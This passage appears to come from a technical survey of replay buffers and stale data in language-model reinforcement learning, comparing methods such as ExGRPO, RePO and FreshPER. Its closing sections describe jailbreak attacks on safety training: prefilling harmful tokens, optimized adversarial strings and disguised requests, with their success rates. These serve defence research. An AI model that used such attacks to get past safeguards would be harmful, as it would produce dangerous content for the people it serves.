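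Both studies mainly compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so they provide less evidence about training on a model's own responses from 50 updates ago. Chen and colleagues also conclude that approximately on-policy data may be enough to limit forgetting. If so, a buffer of recent responses could be enough too.

DeepSeek also relies on fresh text in a later stage of training. For its DeepSeek-V4 models, it first trains specialist models in different fields, partly with GRPO. It then combines them by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes text and learns from the specialists' predictions on that text.

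The main argument for training on old responses is that it saves compute. PACE, a method from Li, Ling and colleagues, lets generation and training overlap and discards surplus responses that have become too stale. It matched the accuracy of training that waits for fresh responses while using 47% less GPU time.

Filtering by age has a cost of its own. Long responses take more time to write, so the model changes more while it is writing them, and they tend to come from harder problems. A program that simply discards the oldest responses will therefore discard too many from hard problems, and the effort to keep data fresh will narrow the range of states in training. To reduce this effect, PACE measures how much the probabilities of a response's early tokens have changed since the model wrote them:

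$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\big|\log\pi_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big|$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens checked. If $s$ is low compared with its values for other recent responses, PACE largely ignores the updates made while the model was generating the response.

### Which problems remain when stored text is a condition

The failures in these experiments come from changing the probability of stored text. When stored text is used only as context, the current model's continuation has an importance ratio of 1, however improbable the stored text has become. The product of the token ratios therefore can't explode, clipping removes nothing, and every negative advantage applies to a mistake the current model has just made. But if the training code stores the continuation and trains on it many updates later, the continuation becomes a stale target too.

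The mismatch in states remains. A token-level correction does not account for how often the current model would reach a prefix, and neither does a buffer of conditions. Suppose half the stored summaries contain an algebra mistake that the model no longer makes. Half of training then teaches the model to recover from that mistake, and a model with limited capacity may lose some skill elsewhere as a result. RC reduces this waste because the current model rewrites each old summary before the trained rollouts begin. The harm is also more limited than with stale targets, because no response can receive 148 times its proper weight. The likely result is wasted computation and a poorer balance of skills.

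Practice with outdated summaries may still help if another model writes the summaries at test time, since those may contain the same kinds of mistakes. A high value of $s$ is therefore a good reason to distrust a stored response as a target, but not to discard it as a condition. PrefixRL depends on prefixes that the model would almost never have reached by itself.

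## Buffers of whole responses: designs and measured gains

Despite these problems, several research groups have built replay buffers that use whole responses as targets, mainly because generating responses takes most of the compute in training. They generally report gains over training on fresh responses alone. These gains could come from wider coverage, since a buffer mixes text from different versions of the model. They could also come from making more updates per fresh response, or from stored successes that provide a gradient on problems where every fresh response fails. Either of these would help even if coverage made no difference.

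### How often to reuse a response

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues, 2026) treats the amount of reuse as an optimization problem. The system divides its GPUs into $W$ workers, which generate responses, and $T$ trainers, which update the model. The workers add responses to a fixed-size buffer, where new responses replace the oldest. The trainers sample responses from the buffer at random without removing them, so one response may be used in several updates.

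Without a buffer, the trainers use each response once, and the workers have to keep up with them. If generating a response takes $\mu$ times as much compute as training on it, keeping every GPU busy requires $W/T=\mu$, and each update uses $1+\mu$ times the compute of training alone. With a buffer, this factor is $1+W/T$, and the developer can choose a lower $W/T$. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives the example of moving from six workers and two trainers to five and three. If the first arrangement was balanced, $\mu$ is 3 and the factor falls from 4 to 2.67. The amount of replay is modest, with the trainers using each response 1.8 times on average.

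Reuse has two costs of its own. Older responses give noisier gradients, and a repeated response adds less information than a new one. Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues combine these costs with the price of generation in one quantity, which should be as small as possible for fast learning on a given compute budget:

$$\mathcal J(x,y)=\bar\sigma^2(x)\Big(1+\frac{y}{\mu}\Big)\Big(\frac1y+\frac1x+\rho\Big)$$

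Here $x$ is the number of updates a response stays in the buffer, and $y$ is the average number of times the trainers use it. The noise $\bar\sigma^2(x)$ grows with staleness. The constant $\rho$ measures how closely the stored responses depend on one another, since training on earlier ones shaped the model that wrote later ones. Raising $y$ adds training cost but averages out more noise. Raising $x$ reduces repetition but makes the data older. For a given $x$, the best amount of reuse is

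$$y^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho+1/x}}$$

Suppose $x$ is 10 and $\rho$ is 0.9, so the denominator is 1. If generation takes four times as much compute as training, it is best to use each response twice, and if it takes sixteen times as much, it is best to use each response four times.

In this analysis, a batch is more "diverse" when it contains fewer repeated or closely related responses. The formula has no term for the states those responses pass through, or for differences between test and training states. The argument for replay is based on the compute saved on generation, and would hold even for a model that never encounters an unfamiliar state.

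In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH dataset, replay slightly slowed learning per update but sped it up per unit of compute. According to *RL Experience Replay*, a well-tuned buffer cut the compute spent on generation by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. Larger buffers made learning slower but more stable, and sometimes led to a higher peak.

Replay preserved more of the model's entropy, and it improved the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts by more than it improved single-attempt accuracy. This is the result most favorable to the coverage argument, because a model that keeps several approaches to a problem will also reach a wider range of states by itself. However, entropy usually falls as training proceeds, so a run that learns more slowly per update would keep more of it for that reason alone. Comparing the runs at equal accuracy would help separate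 the two explanations.

Savings in generation do not always make the whole system faster. *ReFlow* (2026), which describes a system that combines replay with overlapping generation and training, reports that replay reduces the demand for new responses and can lower gradient variance. But it notes that replay alone does not guarantee better end-to-end training, because it changes the load on each part of the system and makes a good configuration harder to find.

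### Which responses to draw

Drawing stored responses at random ignores large differences in their usefulness. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared several alternatives in *RePO*. They trained for three epochs on 1,024 mathematics problems and stored every response. In the last epoch only, they added eight old responses to the eight fresh ones for each problem. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven mathematics benchmarks.

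| Stored responses used | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 38.4 |
| Random | 30.6 | 35.4 |
| All earlier responses | 23.8 | 41.5 |
| Most recent | 35.8 | 42.3 |
| Highest reward | 28.4 | 43.6 |
| Most varied rewards | 29.4 | 36.5 |

Using the most recent responses beat both random drawing and using all of them on both models, although it draws on fewer past versions of the policy. Data close to the current policy therefore seems to have mattered more here than data from many policies.

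RePO's headline gain on the smaller model is 18.4 points over a GRPO run that scored 17.4%. Another run without replay, listed in the table, appears to use the same method and scored 28.2%, which would reduce the gain to 7.6 points. Replay gained 1.3 points over Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation. On the other four models in the main comparison, it gained between 0.3 and 6.3 points. The 10.8-point gap between the two runs without replay suggests that chance or small changes in setup can change these scores substantially.

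Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that replay helps partly by providing a gradient when all the fresh responses get the same reward. On Qwen3-1.7B, RePO took about 15% longer than GRPO, but it raised the share of steps with a useful gradient from 31.2% to 46.1% and accuracy by 4.1 points. With four fresh and four stored responses instead of eight of each, RePO raised that share only from 13.0% to 14.3%, yet accuracy rose by 4.8 points, so the additional useful steps can't fully explain the gains. RePO also trains on twice as many responses per update in its last epoch, and the paper doesn't compare it with GRPO using sixteen fresh responses.

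*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores only successful responses. It first picks a problem, preferring those that the current model solves about half the time, and then picks the stored success to which that model assigns the lowest entropy. To justify this choice, Zhan and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judge the reasoning in responses with correct final answers. Sound reasoning tended to have lower entropy than flawed reasoning. Replaying correct answers reached by flawed reasoning can also teach a model bad habits. Some of their models began to write useless blocks of code for mathematics problems, which Zhan and colleagues traced to high-entropy responses in the buffer.

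Half of the problems in each ExGRPO batch come from the buffer. Each of these problems gets one stored successful response and seven fresh ones, so only one in sixteen of the responses used for training is old. ExGRPO therefore largely replays problems, as Prompt Replay does, and has the current model answer them again. Zhan and colleagues did not test a version that replays the same problems with only fresh responses, so it is unclear how much the stored responses themselves help.

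The table gives their average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks. The last starting model had already been trained with LUFFY on another model's solutions.

| Starting model | Math, on-policy | Math, ExGRPO | General, on-policy | General, ExGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.0 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.3 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 58.3 |
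| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.2 | 39.3 | 56.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.9 | 23.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |
| LUFFY-trained 7B | 48.7 | 51.4 | 60.7 | 60.2 |

ExGRPO's average gains over on-policy training are 3.5 points in mathematics and 7.6 in general reasoning. Without the Llama-3.1-8B base model, the general reasoning gain would be 3.2 points. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, that model scored 0.6% after on-policy training and 59.0% after ExGRPO. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the on-policy model must almost never have given a usable answer. Much of the improvement on this test probably came from learning to give usable answers.

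ExGRPO nevertheless rescued training on the Llama base model, which solved so few problems that on-policy training collapsed, by returning to the model's few early successes. Seven fresh failures alone would give no gradient, but when one stored success joins them, ExGRPO gives the success an advantage of 0.875 and each failure −0.125. Extra updates cannot explain ExGRPO's gains, because it makes as many updates as the baseline and generates slightly fewer responses. However, each step on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 19% longer on average.

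Zhan and colleagues also replaced both selection rules with random choice. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 48.3% to 46.1%, still 0.8 points above the baseline. Careful selection therefore appears to provide most of the gain, but their other tests suggest that differences of this size may be noise. Under their standard rule, the buffer draws from the group of problems solved once in eight attempts 93% as often as from the group solved half the time. A slightly flatter rule raised that figure to 97% and accuracy fell to 46.2%, although the two rules pick almost the same mix of problems.

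The same caution applies to the best share of replayed problems. Accuracy was 45.3% without replay, 46.4% when a quarter of the problems came from the buffer, 48.3% at half, and 44.8% at three quarters.

### How much weight to give old responses

A stored response's advantage depends on which responses it is compared with. Li, Zhou and colleagues got much better results when they calculated advantages for stored and fresh responses separately. With eight of each, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 43.6% with separate calculations and 27.2% when all sixteen responses shared one average. GRPO without replay scored 39.5%.

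A shared average should let the model learn from more problems, since a stored success can be contrasted with eight fresh failures. But it also compares the current model with an older one. Suppose the old model solved a problem in two of eight attempts and the current model solves it in six. The shared average is 0.5, so before any scaling, each fresh success gets an advantage of 0.5 instead of the 0.25 it would get from a comparison among fresh responses alone. The update then gives too much weight to a problem the model has nearly learned. ExGRPO also uses a shared average, but only one response in eight is old, so the distortion is smaller.

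Zhan and colleagues change the weight of individual tokens as well. They replace each token's importance ratio $w$ in the stored response with

$$f(w)=\frac{w}{w+0.1}$$

A token whose probability hasn't changed gets a weight of 0.91. If the current model gives a token a tenth of its original probability, its weight is 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the model learns more from the parts of an old successful response that it is now less likely to write. No token's weight can exceed 1.

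Removing this adjustment lowered accuracy to 41.2%, about four points below training with no replay. Entropy dropped sharply early in that run and later rose above the baseline's, but the model still did worse. Zhan and colleagues had stored correct responses whose reasoning appeared sound, so a correct response is not necessarily safe to replay.

Developers can also change the balance between successes and failures. In Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, the advantage is simply

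$$A=r-V$$

where $r$ is the reward and $V$ is a number the developer chooses. With $V=0.5$, a success gets 0.5 and a failure −0.5. With $V=0.1$, they get 0.9 and −0.1. At $V=0$, failures drop out and the method becomes supervised fine-tuning on successes. Leaning toward successes makes sense for old data because stale failures do the most harm. According to *RL Experience Replay*, this rule gave more stable learning than GRPO when reuse was high, and reserving part of the buffer for correct responses also made learning more efficient.

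### When to discard old responses

Prioritized replay, which helped Q-learning on Atari games, can work poorly when priorities are out of date. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem "priority staleness". Suppose a model answers a difficult question correctly for the first time and the buffer gives that response a high priority. A few hundred updates later, the model may answer the question correctly every time. It can then learn little from the old response, but the response still has a high priority, so the buffer keeps sampling it in place of more useful data.

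Their method, FreshPER, lowers each priority with age:

$$p_i=(|r_i|+\epsilon)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta_i}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, $\Delta_i$ is the number of updates since the model produced the response, and $\tau$ sets the speed of decay. With the usual setting of $\tau=500$, a priority halves every 347 updates. Ma and colleagues motivate the exponential form with a bound on the effective sample size, the number of fresh responses that would be as informative as $n$ stored ones:

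$$\mathrm{ESS}\le n\,e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that generated the responses. The analysis assumes that this distance grows in proportion to the number of updates, which is only roughly true.

The table shows the best score each method reached during training. Sokoban scores range from −1 to 3, and the other scores are success rates. The models have 0.5 billion parameters for Sokoban and the text version of FrozenLake, 3 billion for the tasks with images, and 7 billion for web-style search and AIME.

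| Task | On-policy | Priorities without decay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering with search | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake, text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

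After every update on fresh data, both replay methods make two more updates from the buffer. FreshPER therefore updates the model three times as often as the on-policy baseline for the same number of new responses, which may explain part of its lead. Extra updates alone are not enough to beat the baseline, since replay without decay makes just as many and scored below it on every task. A control that made the two extra updates on the newest batch would have shown whether the older data contributed anything.

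Ma and colleagues' comparison of the two replay methods does not isolate the effect of age decay, although they say it does. Their list of settings shows that the version without decay also corrected for biased sampling, while the default FreshPER did not. They used one random seed.

The effect of $\tau$ on simple Sokoban also looks too large for the change in sampling. Even if every replay update counts toward age, the run lasts about 1,200 updates. By the end, the buffer draws its oldest response 24% as often as a new one with the same reward when $\tau=500$, and 62% as often when $\tau=1{,}500$. Yet the run with $\tau=500$ scored 2.30, while the run with $\tau=1{,}500$ failed completely, at −0.90. Replay might be unstable enough on this task for a moderate change to matter that much, but luck could also have played a large part.

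FreshPER needed other changes to keep training stable. Old responses sometimes produced extreme advantages, so Ma and colleagues lowered the limit on an advantage's size from 20 to 0.2 for the smallest models and for AIME. Under this limit, advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 become 0.2 and −0.2, so a rare success no longer counts for more than a common one. They also turned off the penalty for drifting from a reference model, because old responses were already far from it and the penalty suppressed useful updates. The on-policy baselines for the smallest models used the same settings, which Ma and colleagues had developed for replay and may suit fresh data less well.

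Replay brought no meaningful benefit in two control tasks where on-policy training already did well. It helped more on tasks where on-policy training struggled. This pattern fits the idea that replay gives a model more practice with rare successes, though difficult tasks may also need wider coverage.

*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict age limit instead of gradual decay. The method stores individual responses, deletes any that are too old, and favors those with large advantages. Each batch keeps all its fresh responses and adds stored ones. Yoo, Park and colleagues report better results than GRPO and simpler forms of replay with three sizes of Qwen3 on five mathematics benchmarks. Because a large advantage can belong to a rare success or a rare failure, the method also favors some of the failures that become most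 harmful with age, though the age limit reduces that risk.

Once the model solves a problem in every attempt, ExGRPO discards that problem's responses. To test whether this causes the model to forget old skills, Zhan and colleagues brought back 10% of the retired problems every 25 steps. Average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 45.3% in mathematics and from 58.3% to 57.1% in general reasoning. The wider range of problems did not help, probably because mastered problems replaced more useful ones.

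### How filtering for success can narrow coverage

Most of these designs favor successes, though FreshPER does so less visibly than ExGRPO. On tasks where the reward is 0 or 1, FreshPER gives a failed response a priority of only $\epsilon$, so if $\epsilon$ is small, it replays almost only successes.

Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with algebra in 90% of its attempts and with a diagram in 10%. Each method gives the right answer half the time, so training on fresh responses does not, on average, favor either. A buffer that stores eight successes has a 43% chance of containing no diagram solution. If training repeatedly raises the probability of those eight responses, the model will use diagrams less and less, although they work just as well. Choosing the stored response with the lowest entropy could make this worse, because it tends to favor the method the model is already most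 confident in.

The filter also removes whole problems. Late in one ExGRPO run, the model had found at least one correct response for about half of the training problems, so the other half could not enter the buffer. For the problems that do enter, the filter removes responses in which the model made a mistake and never recovered, so the buffer contains fewer states in which the model would need to notice a mistake.

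A filtered buffer can sometimes preserve coverage instead, depending on whether it favors rare successes or typical ones. If the model has nearly abandoned the diagram method but the buffer still holds a diagram solution, replaying it can bring the method back. ExGRPO's adjusted token weights help by strengthening the signal from text the current model has become less likely to write.

Evidence is mixed on whether replaying correct responses helps. The March 2026 paper on DyJR, a replay method that uses old data to preserve diversity, reports that replaying correct responses causes mode collapse, meaning that a model's responses become too similar. *RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit. Its method trains a model with ordinary reinforcement learning, samples responses from the trained model and keeps the correct ones. A new training run then adds several of these to each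 group of fresh responses. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.2% to 39.9%, a gain of about half a problem on the 30-problem test.

These findings are compatible. Early in the new run, the stored successes probably include solutions the new model would rarely write, which widens the set of states it trains on. But they come from a model that has finished training and may already use only a few approaches, so continuing to imitate them could narrow the new model's range later. Average accuracy would not reveal this narrowing, just as single-attempt accuracy did not reveal the damage from fine-tuning in the PrefixRL experiments.

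ExGRPO's results do not settle the matter either. Its preferred rule, choosing the lowest-entropy success, scored 48.3%, compared with 46.3% for a random success and 46.0% for the highest-entropy one. This is only weak evidence against seeking variety, because the differences are about as large as the one between the two nearly identical rules for choosing problems, and the scores measure accuracy rather than the range of solutions the model can produce. A more direct test would be to train models with and without the success filter, keeping the age of the data and the number of updates equal, and count how many different approaches each model still uses.

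A buffer can also use partly correct responses. Yang and colleagues describe BTP, a method for code generation that ranks stored programs by their probability and the share of tests they pass. *ROSS* (2026) selects segments within a response. Even successful responses often contain mistakes and unnecessary detours, which ROSS leaves in the context while training only on segments it has verified. Training can then include states that follow errors, and the model can learn how to continue from a mistake without also learning to make it. *ROSS* reports consistent improvements over both the models it started from and other ways of relearning from old responses, with no loss of ability outside the training domains. The verified segments are still old text, however, so they can go stale like any other target.

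## Tests of robustness when the context changes at test time

If the last step of the coverage argument is right, a model trained in a wider range of states will lose less accuracy when the context at test time is unfamiliar. Few experiments measure each model's accuracy in both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of context.

### The Reasoning Cache model in other scaffolds

A scaffold is a program that calls a model repeatedly and controls what goes into its context each time. Wu and colleagues trained RCT-4B to reason from its own summaries, then tested it in two scaffolds they had not used in training.

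In Recursive Self-Aggregation, the model first writes eight solutions to a problem. The program then repeatedly draws two of them at random and has the model combine them into a better one, until there are eight new solutions. This continues for ten rounds. The second scaffold, the DeepseekMath Agent, comes from a system for writing proofs. The model writes eight solutions and grades each one four times, giving 0 for a major error, 0.5 for a minor one and 1 for a correct solution. It then rewrites the best solutions using the criticism that came with their lowest grades, for up to six rounds.

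The context therefore holds complete solutions in the first scaffold and a solution with criticism in the second. The table gives percent accuracy on the November 2025 HMMT problems, alongside the earlier results for RC decoding.

| Model | RC decoding alone | Aggregation | Proof agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.7 | 66.3 | 57.5 |
| After standard reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
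| RCT-4B | 66.3 | 70.2 | 65.8 |
| RCT-4B, using RC to write solutions | – | 75.4 | 74.6 |

RCT-4B leads the standard model by 6.1 points with summaries, 5.4 with aggregation and 4.5 with the proof agent. Most of its advantage carried over to contexts of a different form, which gives the coverage argument some support. But the test has only 30 problems, RCT-4B may simply be better at mathematics, and it still wrote the text in its context itself.

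Wu and colleagues also tested the models on FrontierScience, a set of expert-written questions in physics, chemistry and biology. All the training had been in mathematics. With one ordinary response per question, the standard model scored 21.5%, slightly below the base model's 23.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that RC training develops strategies that generalize to new subjects and that standard training does not.

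Other results in the paper weaken this conclusion. With RC decoding, the base model scored 29.5%, the standard model 33.5% and RCT-4B 34.1%. A model trained to refine its full traces also reached 33.5%. So most of the improvement on science questions came from working in several turns, and standard training helped about as much as RC training when the model could work that way.

These comparisons are between whole training methods. None includes a version of RCT-4B with only the buffer removed, so they can't show whether stored summaries contributed to the transfer.

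### Practice on the wrong mistakes

An older experiment shows that practice in one set of states can fail to carry over to very similar states. In 2024, language models were poor at correcting themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems on its first attempt. It was then told that its solution might contain an error, and it solved only 41.4% on its second attempt.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to teach a model to correct itself using stored data. They collected incorrect attempts from the base model, paired them with correct solutions, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. After fine-tuning, its second attempts were only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than its first.

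To find out why, they tracked how well the model, during training, corrected first attempts by the original model and first attempts it had just written itself. It steadily improved on the original model's attempts, even for new problems, but got worse on its own recent attempts. Fine-tuning had changed the model's mistakes, but it had learned to correct the old ones. DAgger was designed to avoid this mismatch.

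A coding experiment suggests the same thing. The fine-tuned model repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3% before training. But when it revised its own programs for a different set of tasks, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The tests differed in more than the source of the mistakes, because every program in the repair set was faulty, whereas a model revising its own work must also recognize when it was right.

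The remedy that Kumar and colleagues proposed, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on fresh attempts. Fresh attempts alone were not enough, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. SCoRe therefore begins by training the second attempt while holding the first close to the base model's. It then trains both, and adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward:

$$\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

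Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two attempts and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Correcting a wrong answer earns the bonus, and changing a right answer to a wrong one brings an equal penalty. With SCoRe, accuracy rose from 60.0% at the first attempt to 64.4% at the second. Without the initial stage the gain was 2.2 points, and without the bonus it was 2.6.

Stored attempts did help when Kumar and colleagues used them as extra starting contexts for reinforcement learning. In some runs, they gave the model old attempts by the base model, explicitly to widen state coverage. They report substantial benefits when training data was limited, but give no figures. This is essentially the same idea as in the 2019 Q-learning study and *Reasoning Cache*, both of which Aviral Kumar also co-wrote. The failed fine-tuning is therefore evidence against imitation from a narrow, outdated set of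 states, but much weaker evidence against giving the model stored text as context.

### Learning to recover from a bad start

Those baselines reflect the models of 2024. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning now often revisit their own mistakes without special instruction, and later research has tried to strengthen this habit by starting the models from faulty reasoning. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) returns to supervised fine-tuning, but masks the faulty prefix and trains only on a new continuation that recovers from it.

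In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on 2,147 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took one of the rare failed attempts and cut it off at a point from which the model would still succeed about half the time. Training from these prefixes raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after training on the same problems without prefixes.

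Most of that gain probably came from the difficulty of the training problems. When Kim and colleagues trained the model on an equal number of new problems that it solved about half the time, accuracy reached 44.0% without prefixes.

Their robustness test is more favorable to the coverage argument. When they gave the trained models misleading partial solutions, accuracy fell more slowly after training on failure prefixes than after ordinary training. The models trained on failure prefixes also benefited slightly less from correct partial solutions, seemingly because they had learned to rely less on the context. Once progress had stalled, replacing the prefixes with new failures from the updated model brought further gains, which suggests that a buffer of mistakes needs refreshing.

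A model may learn best from practicing on mistakes that are not its own. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model starting from three kinds of bad prefix, and adjusted the prefix length for each problem to keep the success rate near 75%. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks and one general reasoning benchmark.

| Starting text | Average accuracy |
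|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 39.6 |
| Random tokens | 40.5 |
| The model's own errors from before training | 40.7 |
| Errors by a weaker model | 42.2 |
| Correct prefixes from the weaker model | 36.6 |

In a separate measurement with fixed prefix lengths, the model's own old errors lowered its accuracy by 14.9 points on average, and errors from the weaker model lowered it by 6.9. Late in training, the drops were 2.2 and 3.9 points. Old failures can thus lose much of their value even when they serve as context for the model to condition on.

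The method targets the same success rate with each kind of text, so this comes close to testing content separately from difficulty. However, random tokens lower accuracy so little that they probably could not reach the target. The 1.5-point lead over the model's own errors is also small, and those errors gave the better result on the general reasoning benchmark.

Xu and colleagues tested agents in familiar and new environments on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Their agent, trained from bad starts, succeeded in 96.3% of familiar environments and 88.1% of new ones, while an agent trained with GRPO succeeded in 80.7% and 79.9%. Their agent did better in both, but its success rate fell 8.2 points in the new environments, compared with 0.8 points for the GRPO agent.

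### Why safety training can be shallow

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, mainly changed the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to one set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but when Qi and colleagues began its responses with an apology and "I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

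The reverse also worked. When the response began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued harmfully in 42% of cases, and with the first 40 tokens, it did so in 57%.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to which states the model visits during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores only responses that the model writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches a state in which it has begun to comply, so it receives no penalty for what it would do there. Kakade and Langford described this neglect of rare states, and it matters in practice because an attacker can put the model in those states.

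To deepen the training, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. After this training, when a response was started with harmful text, the model continued it harmfully in only 3–5% of cases. The model also resisted other attacks better. An attack that adds an optimized string to the request succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's win rate against a fixed reference model on general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. These figures compare the new model with the original, so additional safety training of any kind may account for part of the improvement.

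Later work has found other ways to make safety training affect tokens further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

### Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-controlled test of the argument's last step. Its method, RECAP, puts about 500 words of flawed reasoning in the model's context and trains the model only on what it writes next. The flawed reasoning favors complying when a request is harmful and refusing when a request is harmless but sounds dangerous, so the model earns a high reward only if it departs from that reasoning. By default, RECAP adds flawed reasoning to half of these requests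 and to none of the mathematics problems in the training set.

Peng and colleagues trained two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The main baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning with the DAPO recipe on the same 5,000 prompts, so it differs from their method only in the starting states. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, averaged over three runs. The disguised requests come from WildJailbreak. They are worded to conceal harmful intent and have no flawed start.

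| Model and training | Plain harmful requests | Same requests, flawed start | Loss in points | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 57.8 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 |
| Llama 8B, DAPO | 96.8 | 79.2 | 17.6 | 72.9 |
| Llama 8B, RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 1.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen 14B, original | 68.7 | 49.2 | 19.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 14B, DAPO | 99.0 | 80.5 | 18.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 14B, RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.0 | 91.7 |

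The two trained 14B models are equally safe on plain requests, although a difference could be hard to detect with scores this close to 100%. Better general safety therefore doesn't easily explain the large gap between them after a flawed start. The result on disguised requests is stronger evidence of generalization because RECAP never trained on such attacks. On five other types of attack that alter the request, the 8B model stayed safe 79–88% of the time with RECAP and 52–71% with DAPO.

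The increased caution did not make the models refuse more harmless requests. On one test of this, the 8B model's helpfulness score was 91.9% with RECAP and 78.0% with DAPO.

Peng and colleagues also tested flawed starts that resembled those in training but came from a different model. They trained a Qwen3 model on flawed reasoning by a small Llama model, and it responded safely to 99.7% of requests with a flawed start, the same rate as when the training text came from a Qwen-based model. By contrast, in Setlur and colleagues' experiments with long prefixes from another model family, gains were slow to transfer to problems without a prefix.

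Further tests showed that the kind of state matters more than the number of kinds. When Peng and colleagues used safe reasoning as the starting text, the model ended up less safe than with no starting text. It could earn the reward by continuing the safe reasoning it was given. Giving every harmful request a flawed start also worked less well than giving one to only some of them, apparently because the model no longer practiced starting safely on its own. Passages of 700 words did worse than passages of 500.

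Peng and colleagues constructed these states before training, using other models. Their results are good evidence that training in the right additional states can make a model robust, but their experiments did not test a replay buffer.

### Replaying a model's own unsafe reasoning

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a buffer. During training, a separate safety model checks the policy's reasoning and marks where it first becomes unsafe. The buffer stores the request and the reasoning up to that point. It holds 256 of these passages and discards the oldest first. The policy later continues from a stored passage, and the reward depends on whether the final response is safe and, for harmless requests, helpful.

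Zhang and colleagues compared their method with DAPO and with their own version of RECAP, whose code was not yet public. At test time, they started the models from unsafe reasoning of various lengths. The table gives the percentage of safe responses after 50 tokens of this reasoning and after the full passage.

| Training | Qwen 7B, 50 tokens | Qwen 7B, full | Llama 8B, 50 tokens | Llama 8B, full | Qwen3 8B, 50 tokens | Qwen3 8B, full |
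|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| DAPO | 31.3 | 11.5 | 52.8 | 22.0 | 56.6 | 40.6 |
| RECAP, reimplemented | 38.9 | 14.5 | 72.4 | 40.7 | 60.4 | 40.6 |
| Self-ReSET | 74.8 | 39.7 | 82.1 | 63.4 | 87.7 | 81.1 |

The percentages imply just over 100 test cases per model, so leads of 20 to 40 points are too large to be chance. The method also helped against attacks that hide harmful intent inside reasoning taken from another model, DeepSeek-R1. With it, the Llama model stayed safe 37% of the time, compared with 10.5% for RECAP and 1% for DAPO.

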